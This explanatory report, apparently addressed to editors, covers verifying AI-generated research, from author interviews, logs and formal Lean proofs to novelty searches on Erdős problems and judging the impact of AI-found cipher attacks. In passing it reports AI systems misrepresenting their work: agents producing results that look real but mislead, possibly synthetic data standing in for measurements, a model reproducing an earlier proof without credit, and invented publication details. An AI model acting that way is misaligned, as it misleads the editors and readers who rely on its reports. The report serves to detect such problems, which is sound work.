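- the authors of three could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details;
- the authors of three could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or where it supported a result in its abstract.

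The author who answered every question had still made a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions. Shah rejected that paper but let the author correct and resubmit it. The journal also rejected the other nine. So an author can understand a paper well even though it contains a serious error. It's also possible that an author who can't explain a paper has submitted an experiment that an agent did run.

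The conversations sometimes revealed how the work had been done. One author, while explaining an analysis, unintentionally described p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result). Two authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, and an AI-text detector rated both as entirely machine-written, so written questions are a poor substitute for a live conversation.

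The trial shows that some people submit papers they don't understand, but not how many. Shah chose the papers informally, and all ten came from a group that the editors already considered poor. Even if the seven had been a random sample, three failures out of seven would be compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 82 percent. The trial also didn't compare these papers with ones that the journal had sent to reviewers. One of Shah's aims was to test the journal's rejections, and on that narrower question the results are reassuring, since none of the ten papers was ready for review.

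Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, about three hours each, which is too long to spend on every submission. Shah and three colleagues have since proposed an automated exam called greCAPTCHA, which writes questions about a paper for its author to answer under supervision. They tested it on 31 researchers, who each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. The scores usually distinguished a researcher's own paper from the unfamiliar one, but even at its best the exam misjudged about one real author in five. Some participants couldn't answer questions about parts a co-author had written, and some worried that the exam would disadvantage non-native English speakers.

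### A checklist

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The example is the invented study from the start of this report, in which an agent trained a network 200 times at each of two learning rates and found a difference of four images in 10,000.

1. Ask for the logs, and count the runs. There should be 400, with dates and settings. Logs that the computing system recorded automatically are better than a summary by the agent, which may leave out failures. If the submitter has no logs, the claim can wait in the queue while the editor asks for other evidence.
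2. Open the code. It should load the dataset named in the paper and use learning rates of 0.0030 and 0.0031. Look for typed-in results, random numbers in place of measurements, and comments that mention synthetic or demonstration data.
3. Look at the raw outputs. There should be 400 separate accuracy scores, including the disappointing ones. A file that contains only two averages doesn't show that the runs took place.
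4. Trace one number from the abstract to the data. Recalculate the difference of four images from the 400 scores, and confirm that they belong to the right learning rates and the right test images. Then do the same for a number from a minor experiment, especially one that first appeared in a revision.
5. Check the references. A program can look for works that don't exist. A person should open two or three of the most important ones and see whether they support the sentences that cite them.
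6. Talk to the submitter before sending the claim to a specialist. Ask why the agent compared those two learning rates, what else it tried and which runs failed. Someone who let an agent do the work may not know every detail, but should be able to find the answers in the files.

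## Checking that the result is correct

An agent can run every experiment it describes and still reach a wrong conclusion, so someone has to test the result itself. The day after Anthropic published its attacks on ciphers, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on the blog Cryptography Engineering that this testing is the new bottleneck. Models can now produce real results, he wrote, but they are "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading".

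Green was describing personal experience with research questions and gave no counts. The argument also fits open-ended research better than calculations with a definite answer, on which the best agents now make few mistakes. In open-ended research the model also chooses what to claim, which leaves more room for a result that looks right but isn't.

Readers can test a result in five main ways, listed roughly from least to most effort. The easiest tests also tend to be the most conclusive, but they can't be used on many claims.

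| Test | Cost to the reader | What a pass settles |
|---|---|---|
| A counterexample anyone can compute | A short calculation | The general claim is false |
| A program that produces the claimed output | Often hours of computer time | The method works on the cases tried |
| A formal proof | Running a checker and reading the formal statement | The formal statement is true |
| Independent replication | From a few dollars to a whole new study | The result doesn't depend on one team's work |
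| Expert reading | Days to months | Someone who understands the argument found no error |

### Results a computer can test

Readers could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture themselves, taking almost nothing on trust. Computing one determinant would confirm that the map stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, and putting two particular points into the map would show that it sends both to the same place. But a counterexample refutes only the statement it contradicts, so the two-variable case is still open.

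A checking program can confirm that an object has the required property, but it usually can't show that no such object exists. The program may also contain mistakes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how two problems were removed from a collection of open problems in July 2026 because their checkers would not reliably recognize a correct solution. Some checks give only evidence. A proposed formula that matches a known value to many decimal places is probably right, but it remains a conjecture until someone proves it.

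Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, comes with a program that recovers secret keys. According to Anthropic, finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. Checking it costs far less, since the published program needs an average of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores (it-daily's *AI model cracks encryption schemes*). A reader who understands none of the mathematics can test the attack by generating a new pair of keys, giving the program only the public one, and using the key it recovers to sign a message. If the signature passes the normal check, the attack works.

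The program runs only against HAWK-256, the smallest version. Only the two larger versions matter for the standard, but an attack on them would still take far too long, so the claims about them are estimates. HAWK's designers have since confirmed the general result on a NIST forum.

The attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA was also easy to test, by having the program recover random keys. LEA keys are at least 128 bits long, so a lucky guess is practically impossible and a single success is strong evidence. The tester only has to make sure that the program can't read the key from somewhere else. This test removed most of the doubt while the researchers still didn't know exactly how many encrypted messages the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, or how well it extends to 14 rounds.

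### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof lets a program check every step of an argument, so the reader doesn't have to. Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, is designed to work even if the author is trying to cheat. The reader supplies a trusted statement of the theorem, and the author supplies the proof. Comparator accepts the proof only if it meets three conditions:

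- it proves exactly the trusted statement, with the same definitions;
- it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms;
- Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts every step when it checks the whole proof again from the beginning.

The condition on definitions stops an author from, for example, redefining "prime number" to make a hard theorem about primes trivial. Editors should run the check on a current version of Lean, because older versions have a bug described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

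Requiring formal proofs also keeps failed attempts away from readers. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra 68 conjectures based on open problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularized, with a budget of $300 each. It settled two. The other 66 attempts took up no mathematician's time, because the test accepted only proofs that passed Comparator. If it had accepted ordinary written proofs, someone might have had to read dozens of plausible arguments to find the two correct ones.

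Most of the work falls on the author. Translating a human-written proof into a formal one can take months or years, according to Scientific American, but AI has made this much faster. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol formalized almost all of the paper in eight days of continuous work. On the second day, the formalization exposed gaps in two of the arguments. Several separate AI reviews had missed these gaps, which the model then repaired.

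A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written version is correct. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof that relied on a rule meant to give each object a different partner, but the rule sometimes gave two objects the same one. In the formal proof, Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, replaced it with a rule that worked. The human authors noticed the error only after the formal proof was finished, and had to translate that proof back into ordinary language to see what had changed. The theorem was true, but anyone who had learned the method from the draft would have learned a faulty step.

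### When a proof answers a different question

Lean checks that a statement is true, but it can't tell whether the statement says what people meant. Erdős Problem 728 shows how easily the two can differ. It concerns factorials, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. As originally written, it asked whether, for given positive constants ε and C, there are whole numbers a, b and n such that:

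- a and b are both greater than εn;
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly;
- a + b is greater than n + C log n.

If ε is less than 1, setting a = b = n gives an easy answer. Then a + b − n is also n, so both products equal n! × n!, and the first divides the second. The sum a + b is 2n, which is greater than n + C log n when n is large enough. A Lean proof of this would be valid, but mathematicians would learn nothing from it.

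*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical statements in Lean, traces the problem to the original question, which left out an upper limit on a + b and the requirement that ε be small. The corrected statement also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, where C′ can be any constant greater than C. The easy solution breaks this limit when n is large.

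On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof of Erdős Problem #728 by the AI system Aristotle. The problem's wording on the website that lists Erdős's problems was still vague, so it was unclear whether the proof addressed the version Erdős had intended. A further run produced a new formal proof on January 6, and mathematicians then considered the problem solved (*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026)).

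Similarly, in November 2025, Aristotle had produced a valid proof for Problem 124, but it settled only the easier of the two versions Erdős had asked. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, said that the proof did not appear to apply to the harder version. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that before anyone got excited, a person who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right.

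Checking that a Lean theorem matches the written one is easier for a famous conjecture, which many people have already tried to state precisely, than for a new theorem in a preprint. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), an online discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm the match for a preprint, even with the author's help.

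### How projects audit their statements

*Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 faulty statements. In 48 percent of them, the translation into Lean had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 35 percent came from misunderstandings of how Lean works. For example, its natural numbers start at 0 and their subtraction never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

A separate audit of 100 statements, nearly all about solved problems or simple supporting facts, found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still at least as hard to prove as intended, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, which is the error that would make a valid proof seem more impressive than it is.

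The risk is higher than three in 100 for a newly proved conjecture. Weakened statements are easier to prove, so they are overrepresented among those a model proves. When the project runs automated provers on its collection, inspecting the results mainly reveals faulty statements.

When a prover succeeds, the project has a person check whether the statement was wrong. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics also examine every new statement, and contributors prove simple facts about new definitions. A definition of how common a set of numbers is, for example, should give one half for the even numbers.

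Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, had two AI agents review each of their 200 statements. One compared the statement with the original source, and the other looked for ways the Lean version could mean something unintended. The reviews left no errors that the agents considered serious, but both agents might have missed the same things. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, Bloom, a human specialist, personally reviewed all 18 statements that a model had translated.

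Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because nobody can adjust the statement to suit the proof. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, with only technical changes such as notation. The Jacobian counterexample also passed a check against an existing statement in that collection.

### Repeating the work

Measurements can't be formally proved, so replication matters most for them. In the invented learning-rate study, rerunning the agent's code would show whether the reported numbers came from it. Writing new code from the paper's description could expose a bug, such as counting some test images twice. Using a different set of handwritten digits would show whether the result holds beyond the original images. Each step takes more work than the last and rules out another explanation. *From Solvers to Research*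 (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for formal mathematics between rebuilding a proof file, rerunning the process that produced it and working out the argument independently.

Two teams can still make the same mistake if they share an assumption, or if both overlook the same hidden cause behind a link between a food and a disease. Similarly, a model that repeats a task may make the same error each time. Repeated answers are more convincing if they use different arguments. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture from *FrontierMath Erdős* six times across all its attempts, and an initial look suggested that these disproofs used three distinct arguments.

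### Expert reading

No quick test can settle the whole claim about the AES attack. Running the attack would take about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, or roughly 20 billion years on a computer that performed a billion per second, so nobody can test it that way. Two researchers therefore needed nearly a month to trust the attack, which the model had found in about a week. The several hundred hours that Anthropic's researchers spent also included learning the subject and preparing the paper, so the check alone took less.

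Easier tests could cover parts of the attack. A Lean theorem confirms the identity at its core, and large experiments tested its method for looking up table entries. As *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) states, neither proves that the complete attack works. The claimed speedup is also a calculation on paper, and Green thought it unclear how much of it would remain if someone worked out every detail. For a claim like this, an editor can test the parts that a computer can check and ask the specialist to focus on how they fit together.

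Expert reading takes a lot of effort even when the arguments are short. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematical problems, needed 30 referees to review 39 written proofs in its second round, with two or three for each proof. The referees also considered novelty, clarity and citations, which a proof checker can't judge. But their verdicts were partly subjective, and the organizers will need new reviews for every system they test.

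Combining expert review with formal proof saves experts time. For a result about the Riemann zeta function, two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied Claude's work to understand it and how it related to earlier research. Meanwhile, Claude and another employee produced a formal proof that passed Comparator. When a claim has such a proof, specialists don't need to check every step and can concentrate on what the theorem means.

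### When the reference answer is wrong

A correct result can fail a check because the check is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations with unpublished answers from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation.

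At first the model seemed to have done worse, because several more of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own work, and in every case the corrected solution matched the model's answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts also found broken evaluations when they regraded leading physics benchmarks.

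Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking the answers they had marked wrong, but not those they had marked right. This can raise a model's score but never lower it. The effect is probably small here, because the answers are hard to guess, and a wrong answer would usually be marked right only if the model had made the same mistake as the expert.

When a model and an expert disagree, which one is more likely to be wrong depends on how often each makes mistakes. Suppose that 6 percent of the experts' solutions contain an error, and that the model and the experts make their mistakes independently and never arrive at the same wrong answer. If the model is wrong 2 percent of the time, then the model is right and the expert is wrong in about three out of four disagreements. If the model is wrong 46 percent of the time, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was in the same test, this happens in about one in 15.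 An editor who automatically trusts the expert's solution will therefore wrongly dismiss more correct answers as models improve.

When a model's answer differs from the reference answer, the editor should treat the claim as unresolved and first check that both answer the same question. Two of the physics problems did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was acceptable. If the question is clear, a specialist should look for the first step at which the two solutions differ, which can be much quicker than repeating the whole calculation. In one problem, two weaker models used formulas for five-dimensional spacetime when the question concerned four dimensions. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper instead of the question.

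If both solutions still look sound, the specialist can try them on a simple case with a known answer. If that doesn't settle it, someone who has seen neither solution should do the calculation. Whoever wrote the reference solution should also recheck it, but shouldn't be the only judge. Until someone finds an error, the editor should record the claim as disputed rather than wrong.

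## Checking that the result is new

A correct result may have been published forty years ago. Running a proof checker or rerunning the code won't reveal this, because an old result can pass both checks. The editor has to search for earlier work, and language models make this harder because they can reproduce an earlier solution without naming its source.

### Deriving, recalling and looking up

A model can produce a correct proof by working it out, combining known theorems, reproducing something from its training data or finding a paper on the web. The finished text can look the same in all four cases. The logs show whether the model opened a paper during the run, but not what it learned in training.

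*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question they had wondered about for years: how few checks does a certain kind of error-correcting code need? The code has to exclude every pattern that corresponds to a fully connected group in a network of n points. GPT-5 first defended the answer n with a series of faulty arguments, then produced an elegant proof that at least n/2 checks (rounded down) are necessary. The researchers themselves found a code that needs no more than that. They then learned that Noga Alon had given the same answer in a short paper nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof as GPT-5's. GPT-5 Pro found the paper when asked, in a new conversation, whether it knew anything about the question.

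In other cases there is good evidence that a model derived its result. Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a recent paper on gradient descent, a method of minimizing a function in small steps, and asked it to improve the main theorem. The theorem guaranteed a certain regular behavior for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change. The model extended the guarantee to 1.5/L. The paper's second version had already reached 1.75/L, the best possible value. But the paper was too recent to be in the training data, the logs showed no web search, and the model's proof differed from the human one. An editor can look for the same three signs.

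### What "open" means in a list of problems

Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems gives each problem a status, such as "open" or "solved". At the end of October 2025, it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used to search the literature for solutions by hand. When Sawhney tried ChatGPT instead, it found a reference at once, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to look for more.

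That October, Sellke announced results on ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, repeated the news in stronger words: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil added that all of them had been open for decades (eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both posts). Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers containing the solutions, Bloom explained, and "open" on the website meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologized, as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

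The whole error came from treating "listed as open" as "unsolved". One of the ten, Problem 1043, dates from a 1958 paper, and Christian Pommerenke solved it in 1961. A month after the posts, a report by Bubeck and colleagues, including Sawhney, Sellke and Weil, described the ten solutions as previously published. It also said that GPT-5 had found published partial progress on ten other problems. For one more, Problem 848, the model supplied a new idea that, together with suggestions from people on the website, led to a full solution.

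Bloom also thought the literature search was impressive without any exaggeration, and three examples support this. Pommerenke's solution to Problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, and a published review of the 1961 paper overlooked the solution. Problem 515 asks about an integral along a path to infinity. The paper that settles it proves a more general result in different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer.

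People had been working on solved problems without knowing it. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on Problem 490 before finding the solution in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". The website's list also needed such corrections before GPT-5. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems moved from "open" to "solved", and some of the solutions were already years old (Quanta Magazine).

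A problem can also remain open because nobody has tried it. The mathematician Terence Tao, who keeps a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems, warns there that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have never had serious study. If an AI system solves a 50-year-old problem, people haven't necessarily spent 50 years failing to solve it (The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*). The same doubt applies to *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A single mathematician proposed 37 percent of the conjectures, and for 47 percent of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence has no links or references.

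### Seven hundred problems and 13 answers

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, counted what was left at each stage of a large search. They ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia's own checks left few enough answers for human experts to read.

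| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Candidate answers after the AI checks | 212 |
| Answers that experts could grade | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct, but for a misread question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

The 50 answers that misread the question have the same flaw, in ordinary language, as a formal proof of a statement that differs from what people meant to ask. A reader who checked only the logic would have accepted 63 answers, though only 13 deserved it.

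Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. For five of these, Aletheia had essentially located a published result. One was Problem 333, which some people on social media had briefly hailed as the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI. The answer follows immediately from a theorem in a paper by Erdős and Donald Newman that predates the question.

For the other three, Aletheia produced a proof, and people later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues call these independent rediscoveries but question how independent they were. For Problem 1089, Aletheia never opens the 1981 paper containing the solution in the logs, but the paper's sequel comes up there many times. The researchers consider this a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism, in which a model reproduces something from its training without visibly looking it up.

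The remaining five seemed new, though most were modest. Three each answered only one part of a multi-part problem. The answer to Problem 652 followed immediately from a known theorem, which Aletheia had cited with the wrong exponents. For Problem 1051, Aletheia proved that a certain infinite sum must be irrational. The proof had one minor slip, and it led to a paper with a much more general result.

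Even the count of five is uncertain. The researchers had described Aletheia's partial answer to Problem 935 as a graduate-level exercise well known to experts, and in February 2026 they reclassified it as a rediscovery. The revised abstract still lists five new solutions and eight known ones, while Liu's November survey counts four new.

Thirteen in 700 is 1.9 percent, but that isn't a success rate for solving open problems. Eight of the 13 were not open, and nobody knows how many of the other 687 also have a forgotten solution. The experts graded only answers that passed the AI checks, so Aletheia may have discarded correct answers to some of the other 488 problems. The problems also vary so much in difficulty that another 700 could give a very different figure. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed "open" through obscurity rather than difficulty.

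Experts graded 200 answers to find five that seemed new, or 40 for each. Most of the others were wrong, which the experts could tell from the answer itself. Checking whether the last few were new required a search of several decades of literature.

### A competition question from 2012

One of the three rediscoveries, Problem 397, is simple enough to check by hand. It concerns C(2m, m), the number of ways to choose m objects out of 2m, which is 20 for m = 3 and 70 for m = 4. The question is whether there are only finitely many cases in which two products of different numbers of this kind are equal.

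The answer is no. One pair of equal products is

20 × 70 × C(100, 50) = 6 × 924 × C(98, 49).

C(100, 50) is exactly 3.96 times C(98, 49), so both sides come to 5,544 × C(98, 49). Aletheia gave a formula that produces such a pair for every whole number k from 3 up. The values of m are k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2 on one side, and k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1 on the other. The equation above is the case k = 3.

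Other people soon solved the problem independently, using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. Then someone noticed that it was essentially the same as a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One participant in an online discussion of that test had called the question "too easy".

A thorough search of research journals could have missed the answer because it was in a competition archive, where there was no reason to mention Erdős. The discussion had been online for more than a decade, so both AI systems may have learned from it during training. Neither AI solution is therefore evidence that the other is new.

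### Where the Erdős problems stand in late 2026

In January 2026, Tao called the AI system Aristotle's solution to Erdős Problem 728 a milestone because, as far as anyone knew, it was not already in the literature. However, researchers had found similar results with similar proofs, and for most earlier AI solutions they had later found a published solution to the same problem. In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", mostly by searching the literature, though models also often combined existing theorems (Scientific American).

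Some later solutions were more original. People who tried Erdős Problem 1196 had usually begun by translating it into the language of probability. A GPT model solved it in its original form, and Tao said the solution implicitly revealed a link between whole numbers and probability. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Nature the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

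Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar distinction. They write that many of the AI-solved problems were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques, but they name three clear exceptions: the unit distance conjecture (Problem 90 on the website), Problem 146 and Problem 183. All three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of many papers, so a forgotten solution was very unlikely. Bloom, who had objected strongly to the claims of October 2025, now calls AI's solutions to these problems a "watershed moment".

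In August 2026, the website listed 652 open problems, 33 fewer than in October 2025. Bloom keeps adding problems, so the difference isn't the number solved. For his test with Adamczewski, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures from problems that had mostly received a great deal of attention. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions are therefore better evidence of new mathematics than two solutions to problems picked from the whole list would be. Still, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method.

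Nobody has a reliable total of new AI solutions. Tao has complained that people announce successes but not failures, so the number of attempts is unknown. The successes are also hard to count. In one project, an AI agent attempted all 353 Erdős statements then available in a Lean collection and resolved nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously solved only four.

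### Borrowed ideas in AI-written papers

Most fields have no list of open questions, so an editor doesn't have even an unreliable "open" label to start from. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to compare 50 AI-generated research documents with existing work. The experts found that 24 percent either paraphrased an earlier paper, with a method that matched it step by step, or borrowed heavily from one. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed these cases. The documents did not credit their sources, and plagiarism detectors missed the copying.

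Because the sample was only 50 documents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 38 percent, and the models are now old. The experts were also looking for overlap, and ordinary reviewers may not be. The study is still useful to editors because it shows how ineffective a standard plagiarism check can be. These checks compare wording, and a language model can describe someone else's method without repeating any of the original sentences.

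### How automated novelty checks perform

Many research agents include a step that searches for earlier work and rejects ideas that are too similar. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven such checks. They started with 95 papers that ICML had highlighted in 2026 and that had appeared too recently for the models to have seen them in training. A model rewrote each paper as four proposals for new research, for a total of 380. The rewrites ranged from changing only the voice to giving the work a different theoretical starting point and making its numbers less specific.

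The researchers gave each check a proposal and up to 20 papers, including the original paper. The original contained the proposal's idea, so the check should have rejected the proposal. The researchers then removed the original and ran the check again. None of the remaining papers contained the idea, so the check should have accepted the proposal.

Liu and colleagues also tested 400 AI-generated ideas that were new relative to a collection of earlier papers and that other researchers later published at least in part. Rejecting one of these ideas is a false alarm. The last row of the table shows their own method, ClaimNov.

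| Check | Disguised papers caught, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed, of 380 | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Filter by Si, Yang and Hashimoto | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
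| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Several checks caught nearly all the copies by rejecting nearly everything. The filter by Si, Yang and Hashimoto rejected 359 proposals even after the original was gone, so a rejection is almost no evidence that a proposal is a copy. AutoResearchClaw, which compares keywords and titles, missed more than three-quarters of the copies. ScholarEval's zero is weaker evidence because the tool normally gives a score and the researchers had to choose the cutoff themselves, as they did for ResearchAgent and the second AI Scientist.

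The false alarms matter most when the majority of ideas are new. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are disguised copies. At the rates in the table, the first AI Scientist's check would reject all 20 and about 41 of the 80 new ones, so two-thirds of its rejections would be wrong. ClaimNov would reject about 19 of the copies and one new idea.

In 2024, the first AI Scientist's check approved nearly all of the system's own ideas on one topic. Here it rejected half of the ideas that researchers went on to publish. The two tests used different underlying models and searched different sets of papers, so the check's record with one setup may not carry over to another.

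ClaimNov works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts up to four claims from the proposal and labels each one as a problem, a method, a resource or a result.
2. The program finds the most similar claims of the same type in earlier papers.
3. The model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for complete coverage.
4. A stronger model reads all the matches and decides whether the proposal as a whole is new. If it rejects the proposal, it names the earlier paper.

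The last step is essential because most good research builds on known parts. When the researchers instead rejected any proposal with at least one central claim already established, they caught all 380 copies, but the false-alarm rate rose to 56.8 percent. In a further test, they added one known contribution to each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov let 91 through, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent.

It was much worse at identifying the added contribution. It ranked the correct source first in only 25 of the 100 cases, while an ordinary keyword search using the whole proposal did so in 74. An editor who wants to know where an idea came from should therefore search using the complete description as well as the separate claims.

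In this test, the checks chose from at most 400 papers, and usually 20, so the results don't show whether they could find the right paper among millions. All the papers were about AI. The same model disguised the papers and judged them, which may have affected the scores. Liu and colleagues designed both ClaimNov and the test. Once they allowed for proposals that shared a source, ClaimNov and CoI-Agent were statistically indistinguishable. Either could help an editor find papers to read, but the test doesn't show that either can certify a result as new.

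### Searching for earlier work

An editor can begin by splitting the claim into parts, as ClaimNov does. In the invented learning-rate study, nobody had published the measured difference of four images, but the title claims "a previously unrecognized optimum". Researchers have long known that a network learns badly when the rate is much too low or much too high, so the existence of a best rate somewhere in between is not a new finding. The editor can then correct the title without dismissing the measurement.

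The next task is to search for each part in several vocabularies. Researchers who study optimization often call the learning rate a "step size", and others discuss the subject under "hyperparameter tuning". Language models are useful here because people can give them a full statement of the result instead of guessing the right keywords. The search should be in a new conversation, since GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper only when someone asked about the question afresh. It should also go beyond recent journals in English, because the earlier solutions to Erdős problems were in places such as a competition archive and a paper in German, and a 2014 blog post contained most of the answer to Problem 659.

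Someone then has to read what the search finds. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references in their project, but GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial results. Aletheia gave false publication details for a paper that is still unpublished. For Problem 515, the old theorem applied only if a key term was defined broadly enough, and confirming this took a careful reading.

Searches can still miss a result that follows from a known theorem but that nobody has written down. To catch such a result, the editor can send a specialist the statement without the proof and ask what it would follow from. That is easier to answer than "Is this new?", which requires knowledge of everything in print. A specialist in the geometry of distances might have recognized that Problem 652 followed from a known theorem, even without having seen the problem before. If the specialist can't think of anything, that is modest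 evidence that the result is new, and the check takes minutes instead of a month.

The editor should record the date of the search, the databases, the wording of each query, the models used, and the closest earlier result, with a note on how it differs from the new claim. Bloom, Tao and others post unsuccessful literature searches on the Erdős website. Bubeck and colleagues call such a post a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely to exist. The post also saves the next person from repeating the search.

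The record should include a check of other claims in the queue, because people with the same tools find the same results. Software maintainers learned this from duplicate bug reports. Other people used AI to get solutions to at least three of Aletheia's 13 problems before Feng and colleagues published their own solutions. Authors can do most of this searching before they submit. An editor who receives their record can repeat one or two of the queries and spend the rest of the hour on sources the authors didn't try.

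## Judging how much the result matters

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced two new attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found, one on a weakened version of the AES cipher and one on a signature scheme called HAWK. They cost about the same to find. The HAWK attack is more important, although the AES attack sounds much more serious. AES protects websites, messaging apps and financial transactions around the world, while few people outside cryptography have heard of HAWK and nobody has deployed it. The reasons the HAWK attack matters more also apply to other research claims.

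### A faster attack that nobody can run

AES with a 128-bit key scrambles a message by repeating the same operation for 10 rounds. The new attack covers only 7. Earlier attacks also covered 7, so this one gets no closer to breaking the full cipher.

The attack saves time by storing intermediate results in a large table and looking them up later. At one stage of the earlier attacks, the attacker had to try 256 values and look up each one. Mythos found a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try them. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Mythos found other savings. Anthropic puts the overall speed-up at 200 to 800 times, depending on how one measures the running time.

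Before any of this begins, the attacker has to get whoever holds the key to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, or about 4.06 × 10³¹. Suppose the victim could encrypt 10¹⁸ messages a second, which would take a billion machines each encrypting a billion messages a second. Collecting the messages would take

4.06 × 10³¹ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 4.06 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 1.3 million years.

The attack itself then needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, which would take about 20 years at the same speed. An attack 200 to 800 times slower would take roughly 4,000 to 16,000 years. The speed-up therefore shortens the whole task by little more than 1 percent at best. It would be valuable to someone who already had the encrypted messages, but nobody could have them.

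An editor doesn't always need exact numbers to judge how much a result matters. CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* gives the number of messages as "over 400 octillion", which is about a hundred times too low. Collecting that many would take 13,000 years instead of 1.3 million, but the attack would be useless in practice either way.

A speed-up matters more when it makes an impossible attack possible. Mythos's attack on 13 rounds of LEA did this. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages, about a billion. Since the full cipher has 11 more rounds, nobody has to stop using LEA. But cryptographers can run this attack and study how it behaves, which they can't do with the attack on AES.

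### An obscure scheme that may have lost its future

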